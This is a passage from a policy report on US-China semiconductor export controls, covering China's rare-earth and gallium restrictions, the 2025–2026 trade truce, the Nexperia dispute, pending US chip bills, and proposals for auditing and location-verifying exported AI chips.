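On these figures, even if strict controls caused the strong growth in Chinese chipmaking, and growth would otherwise have been weak, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. The United States would therefore be no worse off by this measure. But the scenarios depend on uncertain assumptions about Chinese factories, and a strong Chinese industry could keep growing after 2030 and sell its chips to other countries.

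Harm to cooperation is the hardest of the controls' drawbacks to measure. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that an early concern with preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI narrowed into an effort to hold back China. This shift could make Beijing suspicious of American safety proposals, and Amodei's own plan eventually requires coordinating with authoritarian governments and verifying that they comply.

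The controls have not stopped the US and Chinese governments from talking about AI. They held official talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise did not require either side to reveal or give up any computing power. An agreement to limit the most advanced models would require much more trust, and China would have little reason to accept one that locked in its disadvantage in chips.

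## What can China restrict in return?

China responds to the chip controls mainly by restricting minerals. It refines most of the world's rare earths and gallium, makes most of the world's strong magnets, and has built a licensing system that includes close copies of several American rules. In autumn 2025, the threat of broad mineral controls helped persuade the United States to suspend a new export rule after six weeks. Both governments have since extended their suspensions into January 2027.

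### What China supplies

| Material | China's share of world supply | Use in chips and chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Refined rare earths | Over 90% | Thin films, protective coatings, magnets |
| Strong rare earth magnets | About 94% | Motors that position wafers |
| Newly produced gallium | About 99% | Radio and power chips, lasers for data links |
| Refined germanium | About 60% | Fast transistors, optical fiber |

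The refining share comes from Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) and nearly matches the International Energy Agency's figure for 2024. The magnet share comes from the agency and the gallium share from the US Geological Survey, both for 2024. The germanium figure is older and less precise.

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Lithography machines use rare earth magnets in the motors that move a wafer quickly and position it to within about a nanometer. Adding dysprosium or terbium keeps the magnets strong when they get hot. Etching chambers have linings made of yttrium compounds because the plasma would eat away most other materials. Deposition machines use rare earths as sputtering targets, which are blocks of material whose atoms the machine knocks onto the wafer.

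AI processors are made almost entirely of silicon and contain very little of these materials, so a cut-off would probably affect power supplies, optical links and spare parts for machines before it affected the processors.

### Why refining is harder to replace than ore

The United States and Australia both mine rare earths, but until 2025 the main American mine, in California, sent most of its output to China for refining. Rare earths occur together in the ore and react almost identically, so separating them takes many steps. Refiners dissolve the ore in acid and mix it with a solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbor. If each round raises the ratio of one element to the other by half, going from equal parts to about 1,000 to 1 takes 17 rounds:

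1.5¹⁷ ≈ 985

A real plant has to separate more than a dozen elements and recover nearly all of each, so it can need hundreds of tanks. It must also dispose of waste that is often radioactive. Dysprosium and terbium are even harder to replace because their ore is concentrated too, mostly in southern China and Myanmar.

Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminum, and germanium mostly comes from zinc residues and coal ash. The world produced only about 760 tonnes of new gallium in 2024. An aluminum company earns little by adding a unit to recover gallium, and a Chinese producer can easily undercut it.

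China also restricts rare earth know-how, and in 2023 it banned exports of separation technology. The October 2025 notices extended the restrictions to refining equipment and to help with assembling, maintaining and repairing production lines, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. The United States similarly barred Americans from servicing advanced Chinese chip plants.

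### A licensing system with American features

China's Ministry of Commerce licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. It began requiring licenses for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to President Biden's expanded chip controls, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國延長對美出口關鍵礦產禁令暫停期* (2026).

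Some shipments evaded that ban, much as some evade the American ones. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico from December 2024 to April 2025, more than in almost the previous three years combined.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China's commerce ministry extended export licensing to seven rare earths and the magnets containing them, whatever the destination. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May.

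The rules of 9 October 2025 went much further by covering goods made outside China. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) identifies in them Chinese versions of the American content test, foreign direct product rule and 50% ownership rule. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* traces their legal basis to an article in regulations China issued in October 2024, so Beijing had created this power a year before it tried to use it.

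China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), sets the content threshold at 0.1% of an item's value. Suppose a German company sells an American one a motor module for $20,000, and the module contains $30 worth of Chinese dysprosium and terbium:

30 ÷ 20,000 = 0.15%

The sale would need a license from Beijing. The usual American threshold is 25%, so a comparable module could contain almost $5,000 worth of controlled American parts before it came under the EAR. But the Chinese rule covers only listed magnets, sputtering targets and parts containing the magnets. Neodymium, the main rare earth in most strong magnets, doesn't count toward China's 0.1% threshold.

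A complete $200 million EUV machine would reach the threshold only if it contained $200,000 worth of the listed metals, which is very unlikely. Spare motors for the machine might well exceed the threshold. Geopolitechs cites a source familiar with ASML who said the company was bracing for the rule and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives.

Mayer Brown (2025) also describes a technology test, which covered items produced abroad with certain Chinese technologies. Under the notice, the ministry would in principle refuse applications for military users, and for companies on its control lists and their majority-owned subsidiaries. It would judge case by case any goods for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometers or smaller, or memory chips with at least 256 layers. The same applied to chipmaking equipment and to research on AI with potential military uses.

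Mayer Brown objects that the rules covered a wide range of commercial goods regardless of their national security applications. CLS Fintech's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025) reports that the ministry had already said the scope was limited and that it would make licensing easier. That promise was never tested in practice because the parts of the notice about foreign-made goods, due to start on 1 December, never took effect.

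### The exchange of autumn 2025

The American rule that preceded these controls took effect on 29 September 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies. Before that, a legally distinct subsidiary of a listed company could buy freely unless BIS listed it by name.

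The rule added together the stakes held by listed companies and also counted ownership through intermediate companies. If two listed companies owned 30% and 25% of a chip designer, the designer was covered. If a listed company owned 60% of a holding company that owned half of a factory, the factory was covered too, although the listed company's indirect share in it was only 30%. Sellers could no longer rely on checking a buyer's name against a list, and BIS could penalize them for a mistake even if they had not known who owned the buyer. A seller unsure of a buyer's ownership had to determine it, find a license exception or apply for a license.

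The two governments then moved quickly:

1. **9 October:** China announced its wider mineral controls. It also put 14 more organizations on its unreliable entity list, according to CM Trade Law, mostly American defense and intelligence companies and groups linked to Taiwan's defense.
2. **10 October:** Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods and controls on "critical software" from 1 November.
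3. **30 October:** Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed on a truce. The United States would lower some tariffs and suspend the affiliates rule, and China would pause its October controls and buy American soybeans.
4. **7 November:** China's Ministry of Commerce, in *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), suspended six October notices until 10 November 2026. Several of them had been due to start the next day.
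5. **10 November:** BIS suspended the affiliates rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026.

China later also suspended its 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

The affiliates rule probably triggered the Chinese controls, but the ministry can hardly have drafted six technical notices in the ten days that followed. Beijing more likely had them ready for the next American measure it found unacceptable.

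### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers buy by the billion, often for a few cents each. Wingtech had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the affiliates rule covered Nexperia after a 60-day grace period.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to take the power to block Nexperia's major decisions. He said the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was managing it badly and might move its technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a trustee's control.

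The Chinese government had leverage over Nexperia because the company made many of its wafers in Germany and Britain but sent about 70% of the chips from its European plants to China for packaging. On 4 October Beijing banned exports from the Chinese plant. Carmakers soon warned of stoppages, and Honda cut production in North America. Later that month Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, so neither side had everything it needed for normal production. Both had partial substitutes. Nexperia also packages chips in Malaysia and the Philippines, and the Chinese plant could look for wafers in China.

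The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. But Dutch court papers show that American officials had said in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to win an exemption from the coming rule. Removing him could both help Nexperia escape the rule and reduce the risk of losing the technology, so it is difficult to tell how much each motive mattered.

The Dutch government could take control of a company within a day, but it could not force China to allow chip exports. Washington and Beijing then settled part of the dispute in their own truce. On 1 November, the White House announced that China would let Nexperia's Chinese plant resume exports. Beijing began granting exemptions for civilian buyers, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation of the company.

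### When the suspensions fell due

The one-year suspensions ran out in November 2026, and neither government let its measures return. Official notices and statements give these dates:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 mineral controls | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 US organizations | Suspended to 10 January 2027, with licenses required |
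| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| China's licensing of seven rare earths | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |

The American extension is a rule that Kessler signed and BIS filed on 5 November, four days before China announced its own extension. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the Chinese ministry gave no details beyond the new date. Xinhua's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026) prints the full text of the ministry's notice on gallium and germanium, which is a single sentence. The 16 organizations still need a license for each purchase, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

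The two sides had agreed on the two-month extension well before November. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying in September that the extension would give negotiators "more time to see what we can do on the economic front". China also kept a 24% tariff and special port fees suspended. Both governments have proposed tariff cuts on $60 billion of goods but have not finished that deal. If neither government acts before 11 January, the affiliates rule and the Chinese rules on foreign-made goods will both apply.

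The truce has not restored normal trade in rare earths. *中國稀土供應商暫停對美出貨* (李, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that several Chinese suppliers had refused to ship to the United States since August because they feared Beijing's reaction. *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (China Daily, 2026) described tighter official oversight that same month. The reports don't establish that officials ordered the refusals, but suppliers that depend on the ministry for licenses may refuse without an order.

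### Have export controls become bargaining counters?

The affiliates rule is good evidence that China's mineral restrictions have influenced U.S. export controls. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the old ownership standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect U.S. national security", but six weeks later it brought that standard back. When BIS extended this change in 2026, it did not say that the danger had passed, and it put off considering the public comments on the affiliates rule. Either BIS had overstated the danger, or the administration accepted a security risk in return for minerals and a calmer trade relationship.

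The United States and China had made a similar trade earlier. In May 2025, while China was slow to approve rare earth exports, BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA to stop selling chip design software to China without a license. It withdrew the restriction in early July, after the two governments agreed on a deal that included rare earth shipments.

The opposing reading is that China's retaliation was limited and won only a delay. The truce left the American controls on chips, memory and chipmaking machines in place, and the affiliates rule will return automatically unless BIS acts again. The United States also tightened its controls during the truce, releasing the remote access rule on 15 November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal, Beijing threatened countermeasures and said the rule broke the leaders' consensus. But the following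 week it still extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a researcher at a Chinese trade academy who called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

That response suggests Beijing does not treat every new chip control as grounds for cutting off minerals. It may also be saving that threat for January, when all the suspensions expire. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the summit left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

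The Commerce Department left more than 100 approved Entity List entries unpublished. If it did so for fear of retaliation, China gained more than the formal exchange shows, though no official document counts those entries as part of the truce. Washington has traded away or held back new measures against named companies and their subsidiaries but has kept most of the older limits on chips and machines. The main exception is the January 2026 rule allowing H200 sales, which the administration has not presented as a concession to China.

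Who benefits from the delay depends on which side replaces its imports first. American and French companies separated rare earths on a large scale before cheaper Chinese producers took over, so the chemistry is known outside China. The Australian company Lynas began producing dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025. That July the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials, which owns the Californian mine, a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main product, to protect it from Chinese price cuts. Building enough refineries and magnet factories will still take years, but it is probably easier than building an EUV machine. A long truce would therefore tend to weaken China's control over minerals sooner than Western control over lithography, which gives Beijing a reason to use its leverage before it declines.

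## What would make the controls depend less on a few officials?

The defense bill before the US Congress would write several chip controls into law, so the Commerce Department could no longer drop them by itself. A larger staff, outside auditors, location checks on the chips and a formal pact among allies could take other decisions away from a few people in Washington. Each of these remedies would create a new dependence, for example on a committee chairman or Nvidia.

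### Three bills in one

The text released on 8 December 2026 combines a version the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June with one the House passed on 22 July. It contains the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted on it.

The AI Overwatch Act would forbid sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Chris McGuire, a White House security official under President Biden, said the ban would last 18 months, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). If the ban began in December 2026, it could end in June 2028, seven months before the current presidential term ends. The same administration could then decide again whether to allow the sales.

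Congress would get 30 days to block a license for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has a similar power over arms sales but has never used it to stop one. Since the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can overrule the executive only through a measure that the president may veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president who wanted to sell H200s would need only 34 senators to sustain a veto. Lawmakers would at least learn of a sale before it happened.

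The Chip Security Act would give Commerce up to a year to require that exported AI chips have some mechanism for detecting diversion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March lets Commerce choose the mechanism, and that the options include "periodic" audits. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. According to Faisal, the negotiated version also accepts either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress would therefore require chips to be tracked but let officials decide how rigorous the tracking is.

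The MATCH Act's negotiators also gave some discretion back to officials. Faisal reports that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier draft banned servicing them. McGuire says the act would still stop exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today, and would oblige Commerce to require a license for remote access to AI chips. BIS's November rule already requires such a license for large clusters, but without a statute BIS could suspend that rule as easily as it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule.

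Passing a law also depends on individuals. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that he first publicly signaled support on 3 December, the day Jensen Huang testified before the committee. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House backing, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defense bill, according to The Business Times.

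American negotiators also could not suspend a statutory ban in return for rare earths. In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Should another department hold the pen?

None of the three bills, as reported, would move licensing or the Entity List out of the Commerce Department. Congress did make such a move once, in 1998, when it used the annual defense bill to transfer satellite licensing to the State Department after reports that American satellite makers had helped Chinese engineers improve their rockets. State applied the rules for weapons, even to ordinary satellite parts. European companies responded by selling satellites free of controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one in 2007. In the defense bill for 2013, Congress allowed most satellites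 to return to Commerce's list but kept the ban on exports to China.

The transfer took control of satellite sales away from a department that also promotes American exports. But American companies lost business with friendly countries as a result, and Congress took 14 years to correct that. Moving chip licensing to a new department would probably carry a similar risk, and BIS's remaining engineers might not move with it.

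It would also have made little difference to the ZTE, H20 and H200 decisions, which the president made himself. A deadline for publishing Entity List entries after the committee votes would be a smaller change and deal more directly with the roughly 100 listings that Commerce reportedly held back. Officials who wanted to delay a listing would then have to win the vote or get the president to intervene.

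### More money and better management

The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal 2027. Since $215 million of that is new money, the agency's budget would nearly double:

450 ÷ (450 − 215) = 1.9

Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully make up for BIS's small budget and outdated technology. A bigger budget also does not necessarily mean more people to assess licenses. GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while the licensing and rule-writing unit gained only one position. BIS used the largest recent increases mainly to enforce controls on Russia and to set up an office for the security of communications technology.

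GAO recommended in June 2025 that Commerce make sure BIS does four things:

1. Draw up a long-term plan for the staff it needs.
2. Help the Defense, Energy and State departments see all the relevant information on each license application.
3. Consult those departments before changing license conditions they recommended.
4. Agree with them on written guidance for using such conditions.

The second and third recommendations would limit personal discretion most, because BIS could no longer decide alone what the other reviewers see or quietly drop a condition they had asked for. Commerce agreed with all four recommendations, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further. GAO still listed all four as open in April 2026. It has no power to impose them, but Congress could write them into law.

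Even with more money and these reforms, the head of BIS could still hold back an application that every department had approved. But more staff would make it harder to blame the delay on workload.

### Auditors, inspectors and customer checks

Avellar and Grunewald propose that private companies do much of the checking. BIS would accredit independent auditors, much as governments license accountants, and could make an audit a condition of export. No such system exists yet. They describe ten methods that they think BIS could introduce within about a year, and rate each by how reliably it would detect a violation:

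| Method | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | High | Cost, staged equipment |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Faked video |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Faked video |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | Swapped serial numbers |
| Location check by signal delay | High | Blind until the chip is running |
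| Stricter customer checks | Medium | Hidden owners |
| Audits of those checks | Medium | Exporters may fail to report customers |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Plausible front companies |
| Audits of computing power rented out | Medium | Customers using several providers |

The researchers based the ratings on judgment rather than tests. A "high" rating means even a state-backed buyer would find the method difficult to evade. That seems generous for on-site inspection, given the dummy servers in the Supermicro case. According to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check on arrival that the company's representatives match the credentials it submitted beforehand, and confirm that the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity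 using the secret key stored inside it.

An inspector doesn't need to test every chip. If 10% of a company's chips are missing and the inspector asks for 30 at random, the chance that at least one of the 30 is missing is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

The same arithmetic makes random return requests attractive. BIS would name a chip by serial number, and its owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy or trade office. This would be only a small nuisance, since data centers already replace faulty chips. One operator of 1,056 restricted Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year. But Shenzhen is about four hours from Singapore by air, so a smuggler might bring a chip back in time. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use a well-known courier, which would make bringing a chip back harder to hide. BIS would also need a register of chips and their current owners,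 which it doesn't have.

Customer checks work before the sale, when refusing a buyer is still easy. Software can search company records for links to listed organizations, but it will miss owners those records don't name. Audits of rented computing power could help enforce the November 2026 rule's limit on Chinese customers. Providers could share usage records, as banks share information about fraud, to identify customers who rent from several providers at once. BIS would have to change its rule before it could stop customers from renting this way.

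Outside auditors would make BIS less dependent on its dozen or so officers abroad and on what sellers choose to report. But auditors have a reason to be lenient when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Economists tested a remedy in a factory pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors became 80% less likely to report excessive pollution as within the limit. BIS could copy that design, though it would still decide whom to accredit and whether to act on their findings.

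### How a signal's delay limits a chip's distance

In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Nobody without the key can produce the signature, and no signal can outrun light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds has traveled both ways, so the chip can be no farther away than:

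200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers

The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance its reply time allows, because cables bend and routers add delay. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would not rule out Guangzhou, which is only about 800 kilometers away. The time limit would have to be shorter for servers near the Chinese border.

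Strict time limits are difficult because reply times vary even when a chip hasn't been moved. Suppose a chip in Singapore usually replies in 3 milliseconds but sometimes takes 30, and the server accepts anything up to 30 to avoid false alarms. The extra 27 milliseconds are enough for a reply from 2,700 kilometers farther away, so a smuggler with a fast private line could keep the chip in Shenzhen and route its replies through Singapore. Rajaraman and colleagues propose reducing this slack by building a 5G radio into the chip's package. In their simulations, the slack fell from 39 milliseconds on ordinary 5G to 2.6 on a low-delay service, which would let a smuggler hide a move of about 260 kilometers instead of 3,900. They simulated only one device on an otherwise idle cell, and today's chips have no such radio.

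The simpler version, which works over the internet, is much closer to use. Engineers have built a basic prototype for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. According to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America, Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, that the tracking was technically feasible, although the industry opposed the bill.

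On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that foreign companies whose business is renting out AI chips must adopt its tracking software, which had been optional. Rajaraman and colleagues note that an operator can disable or remove such software. A missing report would still be a useful warning, but an ambiguous one, because servers can sit in boxes for months before anyone switches them on.

### Security, privacy and trust

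Location checks are only as secure as the key in the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Most smugglers probably couldn't extract it, but a government might be able to.

Nvidia's chief security officer argued in August 2025 that building back doors or remote off-switches into chips would give hackers a way in. This is a serious objection to off-switches but a weaker one to location checks, which only need the chip to respond to a query. However, a location check can also be used as an off-switch. In the design by Rajaraman and colleagues, a chip may compute only while it holds a short-lived permit, which it renews by passing the location check. Whoever issued the permits, or anyone who broke into the system, could stop a foreign data center from working.

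A delay measurement shows only roughly where a chip is, so it need not intrude much on privacy. Software that also reports how many chips a customer has and how heavily it uses them reveals commercial secrets. Foreign customers must then trust both the company that collects the data and the US government, which may demand it. Chinese officials cited American proposals to track chips when they summoned Nvidia over the H20 in 2025. If buyers in other countries become suspicious too, Huawei will gain a selling point unrelated to its chips' speed.

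With automatic checks, officials would no longer decide whether to look for a missing chip. But under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, chipmakers would run the servers, so the government would depend on Nvidia to report that its own customers' chips had disappeared. The Megaspeed case is a reason to have someone else run at least some of the servers.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through CoCom, a committee that met in Paris from 1950. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Any member, including the United States, generally needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc.

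CoCom had no treaty and relied on each member to police its own companies. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway evaded the controls by selling the Soviet Union milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The sales came to light only years later.

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, and a larger group replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996. The arrangement's 42 members agree on lists of sensitive goods by consensus, but each decides whether to license its own exports, and none can veto another's. China and Taiwan are not members. Russia is, which has made it very difficult to add items since 2022. The United States and several allies have therefore introduced matching controls outside the arrangement. In September 2024, BIS introduced such controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and exempted exports to and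 from countries with equivalent rules.

A chip-control body modeled on CoCom, in which each member could veto exports, would be the strongest check on a single government's discretion. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea had each held a veto, President Trump could not have approved H200 sales to China on his own. That loss of control would also make an American president unlikely to join. Allies that trade heavily with China have their own reasons to refuse, and Taiwan's diplomatic status would make its membership awkward. A unanimity rule can also prevent members from tightening a control list that has fallen behind the technology.

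The MATCH Act would instead pressure allies to match American controls. This approach needs no unanimous vote, but it leaves much of the enforcement to governments that did not freely choose the rules.

### Could the same checks support an agreement on AI?

Avellar and Grunewald argue that methods developed for export controls could later help governments verify international agreements on AI safety, and that using the methods now would test them. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls make verification easier in one respect, because fewer governments have to take part if most chips are in a few countries.

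A treaty limiting large training runs would demand much more of these methods, however. Export officials mostly want to know whether a chip is in a forbidden place, but the treaty's parties would also need to know what chips were doing, in the United States as well as in China. The likely cheater would be a government, which would control its own networks and data centers and be far more capable than a reseller. China would be unlikely to accept location reports from servers run by Nvidia, and the United States would have similar doubts about servers run by Huawei.

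The technology for checking what chips do is not ready. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get them into enough chips. If work began at the end of 2026, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips without the meters.

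Inspections could start before all the technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart think that visits, chip counts and security cameras can often substitute for missing technology if governments allow enough access. Inspectors would still need a reliable count of the chips each country had at the start, and smugglers may have brought hundreds of thousands into China. International nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in Iraq in the 1980s, when they concentrated on declared sites and missed a secret weapons program.
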